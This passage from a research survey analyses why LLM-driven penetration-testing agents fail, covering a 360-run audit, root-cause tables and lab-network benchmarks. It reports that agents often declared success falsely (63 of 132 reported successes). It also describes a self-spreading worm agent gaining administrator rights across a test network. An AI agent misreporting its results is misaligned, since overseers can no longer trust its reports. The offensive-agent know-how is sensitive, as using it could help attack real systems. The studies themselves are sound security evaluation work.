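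Newer models do much better on the same network. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash with a revised version of the harness. Each model took over all three domains in three of five runs. The harness still discards the executor's memory after every task, but a separate store now keeps findings and compromised accounts. Happe and Cito do not report how many commands were invalid in these runs, so the improvement could come from fewer parameter errors, better repair or better choices of what to attack. They have published the logs, so others could count the invalid commands.

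*MazeRunner* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides newer figures for other targets. It tested three agent systems with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on ten practice machines released between February and April 2026. Its figures add up to 4,382 invalid commands out of 13,139, or 33%. The invalid rate ranged from 27% to 40% across the six combinations of system and model.

That is close to 35.9%, but the two figures measure different things. MazeRunner counts a command as invalid if it shows any of eight signs, only one of which is an explicit error from the tool. The others include needless repetition, a fourth attempt with an exploit that has failed three times, and a serious departure from the known solution. Explicit tool errors must therefore account for less than 33%, possibly much less, but MazeRunner does not report them separately.

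The share of invalid commands depended more on the target than on the choice of system or model. It was 55% on the two Windows machines, which involve Active Directory, as Happe and Cito's network does, and 26% on the eight Linux machines. The Windows machines were also the only ones rated hard, and no agent got into them, so repeated failures may have driven up their share. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, MazeRunner took full control of one Linux machine in only 79 commands, 7 of which were invalid.

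The rates are lower where researchers count only visible errors. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), two open-weight models attempted hacking exercises. More than half of the tool calls failed in only 6.3% of one model's tasks and 2.8% of the other's, though the first model called a nonexistent tool at least once in 33% of its attempts. *BankerToolBench* (2026) found that 11% of terminal commands failed in investment-banking tasks, compared with only 0.3% of file operations, which agents requested through a separate tool. Across all tools, the error rate ranged from 2.3% for GPT-5.4 to 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the agents recovered from most errors within the same run.

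Visible errors also seem to explain few failures in office work. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran into tool errors about as often in the tasks it completed as in those it failed. *EmailBench* (2026) recorded only 4 failed calls out of 1,170 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model's success rate on whole tasks was much lower. A call counts as failed only if the email software could not carry it out, so a call that moves the wrong message is not included.

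## An audit of 360 runs against known vulnerabilities

Command logs show which calls a tool rejected, but a run can also fail because the agent aimed a valid command at the wrong page. To find both kinds of error, Yu and colleagues gave three penetration-testing systems 20 tasks and read the complete logs of all 360 runs. They checked each reported success against the evidence and recorded the errors in each of the 291 failed runs.

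### Twenty targets and three systems

Each task had its own isolated target with a known vulnerability. The system received access to the target, the CVE number and a goal, such as retrieving a specific file or the output of a specific command. It received no source code or configuration details. The 20 vulnerabilities became public between 2014 and 2023, and most are in web software. They include Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that leaks parts of a server's memory. Because each task includes the CVE number, the benchmark tests whether a system can turn public knowledge of a vulnerability into a working attack, not whether it can find the vulnerability itself.

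PentestGPT, the first of the three systems, uses a model to keep a tree of tasks, propose commands and interpret the output, but a person runs the commands. In this study, the person ran only the commands it proposed and returned the output. Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026) describes a newer version that works without a person, so these results apply only to the older design.

PentestAgent works by itself in a simple loop in which the model plans, runs shell commands and keeps notes. EnIGMA, the agent for hacking competitions, also works by itself and can operate interactive programs that wait for input, the kind that stalled Happe and Cito's harness.

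Two systems are called PentestAgent. Yu and colleagues tested an open-source project by a group called GH05TCREW. Red Hot Cyber's *PentestAgent* (2026) presented that project as new in January 2026. *PentestAgent* by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) describes an earlier academic system that divides the work among several agents and looks up background knowledge. The results below do not apply to this earlier system.

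Yu and colleagues ran each of the three systems with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.1, without changing the system's prompts, tools or memory. Each system attempted each of the 20 tasks three times with each model, for a total of 360 runs.

### Successes and partial progress

A run counted as a valid success only if it produced the requested evidence by exploiting the designated vulnerability. To measure how far the other runs got, Yu and colleagues divided each task into four to nine milestones, which the systems never saw. For example, the task targeting Nexus Repository, a server for storing software packages, had six milestones: finding the service, finding the relevant part of the application, confirming that the vulnerable function was reachable, preparing the attack, triggering the flaw and collecting the evidence. A system could use any commands that reached the required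 state.

The study uses three measures. *Pass@1* is the share of single runs that succeed, and *Pass@3* is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in three runs. *Effective Progress* is the share of a task's milestones that a run completes.

Suppose a system attempts two tasks three times each. The first task has six milestones, and the three runs complete six, three and two of them. The second has four milestones, and the runs complete two, two and one. One of the six runs succeeds, so Pass@1 is 17%. The system solves one of the two tasks, so Pass@3 is 50%. The six values of Effective Progress are 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25, and their mean is 0.51.

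| System and model | Valid runs out of 60 | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Mean Effective Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT, GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6.7% | 15% | 0.42 |
| PentestGPT, GPT-5.1 | 15 | 25.0% | 35% | 0.57 |
| PentestAgent, GPT-4.1 | 6 | 10.0% | 25% | 0.47 |
| PentestAgent, GPT-5.1 | 19 | 31.7% | 50% | 0.60 |
| EnIGMA, GPT-4.1 | 13 | 21.7% | 45% | 0.44 |
| EnIGMA, GPT-5.1 | 12 | 20.0% | 45% | 0.43 |

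The best combination, PentestAgent with GPT-5.1, solved 10 of the 20 tasks, with three attempts at each. The six combinations reported 132 successes, of which 69 were valid and 63 (48%) were false.

On the Nexus target, a system reaches an Effective Progress of 0.5 by finding the vulnerable function, before it has prepared any attack, so a mean of 0.5 is easy to overrate. The systems also rank differently by Effective Progress than by success rate. PentestGPT with GPT-5.1 made more progress on average than EnIGMA but solved seven tasks, while EnIGMA solved nine with either model.

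### Where the failed runs got stuck

Yu and colleagues assigned each failed run to the phase in which its main obstacle arose. For example, if a system picked the wrong page and then sent it a series of useless exploits, they counted the run under attack-surface verification, because the main obstacle was the choice of page.

| Phase | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Target discovery | 18 | 6.2% |
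| Attack-surface verification | 114 | 39.2% |
| Establishing preconditions, such as a login | 46 | 15.8% |
| Triggering the exploit | 102 | 35.1% |
| Result verification | 11 | 3.8% |

Nearly three quarters of the failures occur in two phases: confirming which part of the target is open to attack, and carrying out the attack. In both phases, the system has to adapt general knowledge of a vulnerability to a particular installation.

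The benchmark provides very little evidence about missed services, so the 6.2% for target discovery does not show that agents rarely miss them. The system started with access to the right machine and a CVE number that identified the program to look for. On the invented lab host, this would be like telling the agent that the backup program exists and asking it only to break in. Only one of the 20 tasks required more searching. In that task, the system had to use a reachable WebLogic server, a platform for business applications, to find and attack an internal component that it could not contact directly.

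### Nine root causes

Yu and colleagues drew their error categories from the failed runs themselves. Two of them read the same 60 failed runs, noted recurring problems and merged their notes into nine root causes in four groups. They then labelled all 291 failed runs, and a third expert helped settle disagreements by majority vote. In the table, kappa is the agreement between the two annotators on the first 60 runs.

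| Group | Root cause | Share of failed runs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Binding the CVE to the wrong component | 42.6% | 0.90 |
| Knowledge | Faulty exploit construction | 80.8% | 0.59 |
| Planning | Drifting away from the attack | 56.0% | 0.83 |
| Planning | Repeating a failed step within a run | 66.7% | 0.70 |
| Planning | Repeating a mistake from an earlier run | 35.7% | 0.77 |
| Execution | Tool misuse | 39.9% | 0.73 |
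| Execution | False assumptions about the environment | 56.4% | 0.57 |
| Evidence | Failing to collect the final evidence | 7.9% | 0.65 |
| Evidence | Faulty success check | 49.8% | 0.64 |

The percentages add up to more than 100% because one run can have several labels, and failed runs have 4.4 on average. Each percentage is therefore the share of failed runs in which an error occurred, not the share of failures it caused. Correcting the faulty exploit in a typical run would still leave about three other errors, any of which might have stopped the attack.

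#### Knowledge of the vulnerability

Binding a CVE to the wrong component means connecting its number with the wrong program, page or precondition. In one task, the target was Zabbix, a program for monitoring computers, and the CVE described a flaw in how Zabbix handles database queries. EnIGMA with GPT-4.1 misidentified the CVE as a flaw in phpMyAdmin, a program for managing databases, and then spent its effort probing addresses where phpMyAdmin might be. This is a clear case of wrong exploit selection, because no choice of parameters could have made the attack work.

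Faulty exploit construction was the most common error, at 80.8%. In these cases, the system roughly identifies the vulnerability but cannot produce a working attack. In a task with Confluence, software for company wikis, PentestAgent with GPT-4.1 attacked the right place but kept sending malformed expressions, and the server either returned nothing or redirected it to the login page.

The category includes wrong parameter combinations and wrong encoding, which this report counts as wrong parameters, but also missing steps and attacks with no way of returning the result. The models in PentestEval also often failed at this stage, even when they were given the right weakness.

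In the cases Yu and colleagues describe, the systems mostly wrote their own requests and scripts. Using a suitable Metasploit module, where one exists, prevents some of these errors because the module already contains the correct procedure.

#### Planning after a setback

More than half of the failed runs drifted into work largely unrelated to the attack, like the EnIGMA run that began guessing at protocols after repeated timeouts. Two thirds repeated a step that had already failed. In the Heartbleed task, EnIGMA with GPT-4.1 tried to edit an exploit script, and its editing tool rejected the change with an explicit instruction not to repeat it. EnIGMA tried the same edit again later in the run.

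Runs that drifted were moderately more likely to repeat failed steps than runs that did not. The rate was 74.8% for runs that drifted, and Yu and colleagues' counts imply about 56% for the rest. They describe the link between drift and repetition as particularly strong on the basis of the 74.8% figure. Part of the difference may come from EnIGMA, which had high rates of both errors.

#### Tools and the environment

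Tool misuse means choosing a relevant tool and using it wrongly. To attack the web server Tomcat, EnIGMA with GPT-4.1 installed a suitable Python library and wrote a script that used it. The script stopped immediately because it called a function that the library does not have. This error resembles the invented module paths and options in the tests of single decisions, and it is the kind of wrong parameter that software rejects.

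The 39.9% for tool misuse is a share of runs, while Happe and Cito's 35.9% is a share of commands, so the two figures are not directly comparable, though they are close. In every run of Happe and Cito's study, at least a quarter of the commands were invalid. If Yu and colleagues' annotators had counted every mistyped option, they would probably have found tool misuse in nearly all runs, so they seem to have left out small mistakes that the system soon corrected.

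False assumptions about the environment were more common, at 56.4%. The system relies on a command, library, file or path that does not exist. When PentestAgent with GPT-4.1 attacked a website running Drupal, it passed the server's response to jq, a small program for reading structured data, but jq was not installed. As a result, the system never read the response, though the exploit may have been sound.

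The error occurred in 28 of PentestGPT's 101 failed runs, compared with 68 of 95 for both PentestAgent and EnIGMA. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the person who ran PentestGPT's commands. But that person was not supposed to correct anything, so the software on the machine they used may also have contributed.

### From a faulty check to a false success

In only 7.9% of the failed runs, the system had a working attack but failed at the last step, collecting the evidence. In one of these runs, PentestAgent with GPT-5.1 had to report the number of lines in a file on a Confluence server. It ran a command that counted the lines and saved the number on the server, but could not read the number back.

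Faulty success checks were far more common. In a WebLogic task, PentestGPT with GPT-5.1 sent an exploit that should have returned the name of the account it controlled. The server returned a general error message instead, but PentestGPT treated the step as complete and continued as if it could run commands on the server.

This label applies to 145 failed runs, but the systems falsely reported success only 63 times. In at least 82 runs, a system accepted weak evidence at some point without falsely claiming success at the end. A faulty check in the middle of a run is still harmful, because the system stops working on the failed step and builds on a result that does not exist.

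It also explains why result verification accounts for only 3.8% of failures in the table of phases. When a system misread the evidence, something had usually already gone wrong in an earlier phase, and Yu and colleagues assigned the run to that phase.

The overall rate of faulty checks is 49.8%, but the rate varies widely between systems. EnIGMA accounts for 81 of the 145 runs with a faulty check. With GPT-5.1, it made the error in 43 of its 48 failed runs, while PentestGPT made it in only 3 of 45, so the rate evidently depends on more than the model.

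Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues (2026), in *Ulysses*, found a similar problem with newer models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Their agents tried to exploit flaws in web applications, and some versions had to judge whether their own attacks had worked. Only 42.2% of the exploits these agents declared successful were genuine. The figure was 19.3% for a simpler agent that could not explore several lines of attack in parallel. Oke and colleagues attribute this to the agents trusting their own reasoning too much when they could not observe the effect of an attack.

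In Yu and colleagues' study, 52% of the reported successes were valid. All of the targets in that study were vulnerable, whereas most of Oke and colleagues' test cases were not, so the agents in Oke and colleagues' study had more opportunities to report an exploit where none was possible. The gap between the two studies therefore does not mean that newer models are worse at judging success.

### What the newer model changed

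With GPT-5.1, the three systems together had 46 valid runs out of 180, twice as many as with GPT-4.1. The improvement came entirely from PentestGPT and PentestAgent. In the next table, the first number in each cell is for GPT-4.1 and the second is for GPT-5.1, each out of 60 runs. The error rows count only failed runs.

| Runs with | PentestGPT | PentestAgent | EnIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid success | 4 → 15 | 6 → 19 | 13 → 12 |
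| The wrong component | 31 → 21 | 22 → 17 | 19 → 14 |
| Faulty exploit construction | 35 → 28 | 48 → 38 | 43 → 43 |
| A repeated failed step | 29 → 37 | 41 → 16 | 40 → 31 |
| Tool misuse | 15 → 20 | 20 → 12 | 26 → 23 |
| False assumptions about the environment | 15 → 13 | 43 → 25 | 35 → 33 |
| A faulty success check | 18 → 3 | 26 → 17 | 38 → 43 |

With a stronger model, PentestAgent's failed runs fell from 54 to 41, and those with a faulty exploit fell from 48 to 38. Faulty exploit construction became less frequent but was still the most common error. Yu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a stronger model does little about it, because it remained in about nine out of ten failed runs.

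The conclusion holds fully for EnIGMA. With GPT-5.1, it picked the wrong component less often, but the number of runs with a faulty exploit did not change, and the success rate did not change meaningfully. Yu and colleagues suggest that once EnIGMA has settled on the wrong part of the target, its error-repair process keeps refining an attack that cannot work. That would explain why it drifted in about nine out of ten failed runs with either model. PentestAgent drifted in only 9 of its 41 failed runs with GPT-5.1.

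PentestGPT with GPT-5.1 succeeded more often but also misused tools and repeated failed steps in more runs. Its task tree, which is meant to keep the model on course, is only part of the prompt, and no software forces the model to abandon a failed branch.

Both models are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, according to Willison's *GPT-4.1* (2025), and GPT-5.1 followed in November. GPT-5.1's reasoning setting may matter more than its age. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025), the model does not reason before it answers unless the developer turns reasoning on, which OpenAI recommends for complex tasks. Yu and colleagues do not state which setting they used. If they kept the default, they tested GPT-5.1 without one of its main strengths. Given Sinha and colleagues' results, reasoning might have reduced the repeated errors in particular.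 Audits of newer models are needed to find out which of these errors remain.

### Why three attempts helped less than expected

PentestAgent with GPT-5.1 succeeded in 31.7% of its runs. If every run on every task had the same independent chance of success, three attempts would solve a task with probability

1 − (1 − 0.317)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.68

so PentestAgent should have solved 68% of the tasks. It solved 50%. For PentestGPT with GPT-5.1, the same calculation gives 58%, but the actual figure was 35%. For the other four combinations the gap was between 2 and 7 percentage points, which on 20 tasks amounts to one or two tasks at most.

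One possible explanation is that the systems repeat their mistakes, but a gap also appears when some tasks are simply harder than others. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a separate success rate for each task. If task *i* has a success rate of *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, then *k* independent attempts solve it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup>

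and the expected share of solved tasks is the average of these values. Extra attempts are wasted on tasks with a rate near zero, and they add little on tasks that the system nearly always solves.

PentestAgent's results fit this well. With GPT-5.1, it never solved ten of the 20 tasks, and it succeeded in 19 of 30 runs (63%) on the other ten. If the true success rates were 0% and 63%, three independent attempts per task would solve about 9.5 of the 20 tasks, or 48%. PentestAgent solved ten, or 50%. The estimate is rough because three runs are too few to show that the system can't solve a task.

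*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a programming study with more repetitions, shows how much success rates can vary between tasks. An agent attempted 128 coding tasks eight times each and succeeded in 19.5% of runs. If it had had a 19.5% chance of success on every task, it would have failed all eight attempts on about 23 tasks. Instead, it failed all eight on 83 tasks, succeeded every time on 10, and had mixed results on 35.

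Rerunning the same agent therefore soon stops helping a tester. Because some tasks are possible for the agent and others are impossible, five attempts would solve almost all of the possible ones, for an overall success rate of about 50%. If every task had the same 31.7% chance of success, five attempts would solve 85% of them.

The logs provide better evidence of repeated mistakes. In 35.7% of the failed runs, the system made a mistake that it had already made in an earlier run of the same task. For example, EnIGMA with GPT-5.1 attacked the wrong page of the Drupal site, the user registration page, in both its second and third runs. Since a first run has no earlier run to repeat, if the annotators labeled mistakes as repeated only in second and third runs, the label must apply to roughly half of the failures in those runs.

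Yu and colleagues interpret these repetitions as a weakness of memory and recommend that systems carry lessons from one run to the next. But the runs were meant to be independent, so a system could not learn from the previous one. The repetitions across runs are better evidence that a model tends to make the same choice when it faces the same situation, as GPT-3.5 did in Moskal and colleagues' test. The repetitions within a run are more clearly a failure to learn, since the system had already received the feedback.

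### How far the annotators agreed

All these frequencies depend on human judgement. Two people may agree that a run failed but disagree about whether the system misused a tool or made a false assumption about the machine. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement in the table of root causes, corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>c</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>c</sub>)

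where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of cases on which the annotators agree, and *p*<sub>c</sub> is the share expected by chance.

The annotators agreed most on whether the agent had bound the CVE to the wrong component, with a kappa of 0.90. They disagreed on only 3 of the 60 runs, probably because it is easy to check which program a CVE belongs to. They agreed least on false assumptions about the environment, with a kappa of 0.57 and 12 disagreements, so the 56.4% for this cause is one of the least certain figures in the study. Agreement on faulty success checks was only slightly higher, with a kappa of 0.64 and 11 disagreements.

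Kappa can be low even when annotators rarely disagree. They agreed on 97% of the runs about the label for failing to collect the final evidence, but kappa was only 0.65. Kappa discounts agreement expected by chance, which is high for a rare label because two annotators who almost never use it will agree most of the time anyway. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the effect with eye examinations of 60 dogs. Two examiners agreed on 88% of the left eyes, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the eyes passed. When the researchers altered the data so that about half of the eyes passed, but kept the number of disagreements the same, kappa rose to 0.77.

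Very common labels have the same effect, which may partly explain the low value of 0.59 for faulty exploit construction. The annotators agreed on that cause in 85% of the runs. Faulty exploit construction would still be the most common root cause even if its true figure were ten points lower than 80.8%.

The values in the table may also overstate agreement somewhat. The annotators wrote down their own labels for the 60 runs, discussed them, and then sorted the original labels into the nine final categories to calculate agreement. When they applied the finished categories to all 291 failed runs, the average kappa fell from 0.71 to 0.65. They agreed about equally well on the phase in which a run got stuck, with a kappa of 0.73 on the first 60 runs. A fair number of mistaken labels would not change the finding that failures are concentrated in attack-surface verification and exploit triggering,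 but they could erase a difference of a few percentage points between two root causes.

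## Lab networks with many hosts: missed services and wrong targets

Yu and colleagues could learn little about missed services from their audit, because each run started with access to the right machine. In other tests, the agent starts with only a range of network addresses and has to find the hosts, work out which programs they run and decide what to attack.

### One vulnerable service among harmless ones

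*Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced TermiBench, a benchmark of 510 hosts. Each host has one vulnerable service and up to seven harmless ones drawn at random from 14 applications common on the internet. The vulnerable services cover 30 CVEs from 2015 to 2025. An agent succeeds if it opens a shell on the host.

Mai and colleagues ran three systems on 230 of the hosts. Each system had five attempts per host, and a host counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. An autonomous version of PentestGPT solved no hosts with any of four models. In more than half of its attempts, it wrote nmap commands with a placeholder instead of the target's address. With this wrong parameter, the scan finds nothing, so the agent misses the host's services.

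VulnBot, an earlier research system, solved between 3 and 15 hosts depending on the model. It did worst with GPT-5, which wrote longer commands that chained several programs together, and VulnBot's software could not handle them.

TermiAgent, the researchers' own system, did much better. It has a large collection of prepared exploits and gives the model only the parts of its notes relevant to the next decision. The table shows how many hosts it solved with three of the models.

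| Services on the host | Hosts | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 9 (30%) | 17 (57%) | 12 (40%) |
| 2 | 50 | 21 (42%) | 31 (62%) | 20 (40%) |
| 4 | 50 | 21 (42%) | 30 (60%) | 21 (42%) |
| 6 | 50 | 17 (34%) | 26 (52%) | 29 (58%) |
| 8 | 50 | 23 (46%) | 24 (48%) | 36 (72%) |
| All | 230 | 91 (40%) | 128 (56%) | 118 (51%) |

According to the paper's text, every model had a success rate above 50%, but GPT-5 reached 40%. The figures for the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, do not add up to its stated total, so the table leaves that model out.

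Harmless services had no consistent effect on the agents' results. DeepSeek-V3 did somewhat worse on hosts crowded with them, while Qwen3-30B did much better. Extra services are unlikely to help an attacker, so chance and differences between the sampled hosts probably explain much of Qwen3-30B's better results.

The length of the agent's notes mattered far more. When Mai and colleagues put all of the notes into the prompt, TermiAgent with Qwen3-30B solved only 39 hosts instead of 118. It lost about half of its successes on machines with eight services and roughly seven in ten on hosts with fewer, so too much text in the prompt evidently hurt the agent even when the host had few services. Mai and colleagues conclude that selecting notes is especially important on the eight-service machines, where the drop was largest in absolute terms, at nearly 20 hosts, but TermiAgent also had the most successes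 to lose there.

### How an agent overlooks a service

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) classified the failed attacks in a University of Toronto experiment with a self-spreading agent. The agent used a small open-weight model from 2025 in an isolated network of 33 hosts. Over 15 seven-day runs, it made 954 attempts to gain administrator rights on a host. It identified the host's weakness in 785 attempts (82%) and gained administrator rights in 346 of those (44%), or 36% of all attempts.

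The other 608 attempts failed for these reasons:

| Reason for failure | Attempts | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| *Before identifying the weakness* | | |
| Did not recognise the weakness despite enough information | 98 | 16% |
| Found the port but did not examine the service closely enough | 54 | 9% |
| Other, including missed ports and services | 17 | 3% |
| *After identifying the weakness* | | |
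| Wrote a faulty exploit or set up a tool wrongly | 288 | 47% |
| Did not locate the vulnerable component | 108 | 18% |
| Other, including attacks on the wrong vulnerability | 43 | 7% |

The agent overlooked a port or service in at most 17 attempts, less than 2% of the total. Conditions were favourable, since no host ran an active firewall and the agent had a week. On the invented lab host, by contrast, a default nmap scan would miss the backup program on port 47310.

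Coarse fingerprinting can also make an agent miss a service. A scan may show a web server on port 80, while the weakness is in an application behind it, on a page the agent never requests. Guan and colleagues give this as an example of the 54 attempts in which the agent did not examine the service closely enough. Counting all 54 as missed services raises the total to at most 71 attempts, or 7%.

Even an exact version number helps only if the agent connects it with the right vulnerability. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), seven systems attacked a web server running Apache 2.4.50, which has a well-known flaw, and only two ever exploited it. Systems based on the model DeepSeek-V3.2 could not reliably match the information they had gathered to the correct CVE, and the same system could succeed in one run and fail in another.

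When an agent has the vulnerable service in its notes but concentrates on harmless ones, the error is wrong exploit selection rather than a missed service. Guan and colleagues found that the agent sometimes concentrated on familiar programs, such as remote-login and web servers, and neglected the unusual program that was vulnerable. They attribute this to the model's training. On the invented host, such an agent would see all three ports and still spend its time on ports 22 and 80.

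The 98 recognition failures also include attempts in which the agent chose the right web application but listed generic weaknesses that the application did not have. In others, it recognised the software but matched it to the wrong CVE, much as EnIGMA did when it mistook a Zabbix flaw for one in phpMyAdmin.

The 82% needs some qualification. The agent listed suspected vulnerabilities and a language model checked whether the real one was on the list, so a longer list was more likely to count as a correct identification. A language model also chose the reasons for failure from a fixed set after seeing the correct solution, so the larger categories are more trustworthy than the small ones.

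### Faulty exploits and hidden components

Of the agent's 439 failures after it had identified the weakness, 66% came from errors in the exploit or the tool's configuration. The agent made syntax errors, gave tools the wrong options or targets, or completed one step of an attack without using its result in the next. In another 25%, it knew the type of weakness but not which page, input field or service contained it. On websites, it often wasted steps on page addresses it had invented.

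These results agree with Yu and colleagues' audit, where faulty exploit construction was also the most common error. But they come from a small model, and Guan and colleagues expect such errors to become rarer as models get better at writing code.

A few difficult hosts also pull the average down. The agent kept returning to hosts it had failed to take over, so these hosts contributed many more attempts than the easy ones. Four hosts with web weaknesses accounted for 222 attempts and only 10 successes. When Guan and colleagues gave every host equal weight, the success rate after identification was 52% for known CVEs and 55% for other weaknesses, such as default passwords and insecure settings.

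One of those four hosts had the Apache Struts flaw that Claude Opus 4 exploited with Metasploit in Ezetta and Feng's demonstration. The Toronto agent succeeded on that host once in 54 attempts. The tasks differed because the Toronto agent also had to use a second weakness to get administrator rights, but the result shows how much one host can affect an error count.

### Several plausible targets

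An agent that has listed the right vulnerability may still attack another one first. Guan and colleagues count this error among the remaining 43 attempts, so it accounts for at most a tenth of the failures after identification. That share is surprisingly low given how badly models ranked weaknesses in PentestEval. A partial explanation is that the Toronto agent often worked on one host at a time with only a few serious candidates, while the PentestEval models had to rank a whole list as the experts did.

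A harmless service can look promising because its version number may seem vulnerable even though the security fixes have been applied, or because a familiar program gives the model more to try. A failed attack rarely shows why it failed, so the agent has little reason to move on.

In some of the Toronto attempts, the agent used the correct exploit but the service did not respond, probably because an earlier attempt had damaged it. An agent that takes the lack of response as evidence that the service is not vulnerable will discard the right target.

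Repeated attempts make up for a poor choice of target only if the choice varies. Suppose a host has eight services that look equally promising, and the agent can examine three of them per attempt. One attempt has a 37.5% chance of including the right one. If the agent makes a fresh random choice each time, five attempts have a 90% chance, but if it picks the same three services every time, the chance stays at 37.5%. Real agents probably fall in between, because they tend to repeat their choices.

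TermiBench counts a host as solved if the agent succeeds once in five attempts. An agent that often starts with the wrong service can therefore still score well if its choices vary between attempts. This may be another reason success did not fall steadily as Mai and colleagues added harmless services. A tester who runs the agent only once would be more likely to see it fail because of a bad choice.

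### Knowledge that goes out of date between hosts

In a network, the agent must also remember what it learned on one host and use it correctly on the next. Testers call moving from host to host lateral movement. Researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that agents often fail at this step. Markovic (2026) summarises their review for Help Net Security in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*.

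According to the review, agents keep relying on outdated information or record information under the wrong host, account or network route. The reviewers attribute most failures of lateral movement to outdated information about the network, such as passwords that no longer work or routes that no longer match.

Suppose a lab has two machines, and the agent finds the second machine's administrator password in a file on the first. If the agent's notes list the password under the first machine, it may try the password there and discard it after the login fails. If the notes are right but someone has since changed the password, the login to the second machine also fails. The two failures need different fixes, and the agent can tell them apart only if it has recorded where it found the password and where the password should work.

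The reviewers recommend that an agent record a password's source, owner, permitted target and expiry date before trying it. They also advise against letting the model that carries out an action decide whether it worked, since agents often accept plausible output as proof. A better record of the network may help a great deal, since the research system Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 environments, compared with 3 for the strongest alternative.

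The reviewers also cite the low success rate of PentestEval's pipeline, but its web-facing targets make it weak evidence about movement between hosts.

In the Toronto study, the agent could enter five of the 33 hosts only with a password from elsewhere in the network. On the two where the password was the main obstacle, it succeeded in 20 of 78 attempts. It identified the weakness in about 81% of attempts on such hosts, so it apparently often knew that it needed a password but did not have the right one. Guan and colleagues' list of reasons for failure has no category for a missing password, so some of these attempts may be classified as faulty exploits, although better code would not have helped.

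### Tests without a fixed goal

TermiBench requires a shell on each host, and many other tests require a particular file. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) argue that such goals reward the wrong behaviour. Penetration-test customers want to know about as many real weaknesses as possible, and an agent that stops after its first successful attack may miss the rest.

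Conde and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Ethiack, propose scoring the agent's findings instead. Experts first list the target's known vulnerabilities. A language model then compares each finding with the list and marks every entry the finding might describe. Finally, an algorithm pairs as many findings as possible with the entries marked for them, using each finding and each entry at most once.

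For example, suppose a target has four known vulnerabilities, A to D, and the agent reports five findings. The first could describe A or B, the second only A, the third and fourth both describe C, and the fifth matches nothing. The algorithm pairs the first finding with B, the second with A and the third with C, because pairing the first with A would leave the second without a match. The fourth finding is a duplicate. The agent has found three of the four vulnerabilities, so its recall, the share of known vulnerabilities that it found, is 75%.

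The fifth finding may be a false alarm or a real vulnerability that the experts overlooked. Conde and colleagues therefore want experts to review unmatched findings periodically, add the real ones to the list and recalculate the scores. Otherwise an agent can lose points for finding a real vulnerability that is missing from the list.

They also recommend combining the findings of several runs. If an agent finds A and B out of four known vulnerabilities in one run, A and C in the next, and A and B again in the third, its average recall is 50%, but the three runs together find 75%. An agent that finds A and B every time has the same average recall, but its second and third runs add nothing. The first agent is more useful to a tester who can run it several times.

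This method measures missed vulnerabilities better than a test with a single goal, but it does not show why the agent missed them. Vulnerability D would be missing from the findings whether the agent never scanned its port, fingerprinted the service wrongly, or saw it and chose to attack something else. Researchers still have to read the run logs to tell these errors apart.

### How much the test reveals at the start

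Differences in starting information make it hard to compare how often agents miss services.

| Study | What the agent received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' audit | The machine and the CVE number | 6% of failed runs got stuck in target discovery |
| Guan and colleagues | A network in which every host had a weakness | The weakness was on the agent's list in 82% of attempts |
| Mai and colleagues | A range of addresses, with up to seven harmless services per host | TermiAgent solved 40% to 56% of hosts with the three models above |

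The figures in the table measure different things, so they do not give a common error rate. Yu and colleagues counted where runs failed, Guan and colleagues counted correct suspicions, and Mai and colleagues counted completed attacks. When TermiAgent failed to solve a host, it may have missed a service, or it may have found the service and used a faulty exploit.

In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, a separate study from the audit, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well agents identify a vulnerability independently of how well they exploit it. Five systems running on Gemini 3 Pro each faced 50 web targets. In the first stage, the system had to name the target's CVE by itself. If it failed, the researchers gave it the correct one before the second stage, in which it had to carry out the attack.

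| Five systems, 50 targets each | Named the right CVE | Carried out the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without reference material | 54% | 57% |
| With a library of tested example attacks | 87% | 75% |

The best system, Hexstrike-AI, named the right CVE for 54% of targets and carried out 66% of the attacks without the library, and scored 90% on both with it. On average, finding the vulnerability was about as hard as exploiting it when systems lacked the library, and easier when they had it. The paper's abstract reports a larger gap, with success rates of up to 90% for attacks and about 50% for finding the vulnerability, because it compares the best system with the library to systems without it.

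Requiring the agent to name the exact CVE is also stricter than Guan and colleagues' test, which only required the right weakness to appear on a list. This difference may explain part of the gap between 54% and 82%, even though the Toronto agent used a smaller model.

The clearest evidence about starting information comes from Mai and colleagues, who changed only the instructions in Auto-Pen-Bench, a set of 33 hacking exercises. These instructions normally include hints such as the entry point or the steps of the attack. The researchers reduced them to the address range and the goal.

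| System and model | Solved with hints | Solved without hints |
|---|---|---|
| TermiAgent, DeepSeek-V3 | 15 | 8 |
| TermiAgent, Qwen3-30B | 15 | 10 |
| VulnBot, DeepSeek-V3 | 9 | 3 |
| VulnBot, Qwen3-30B | 7 | 2 |

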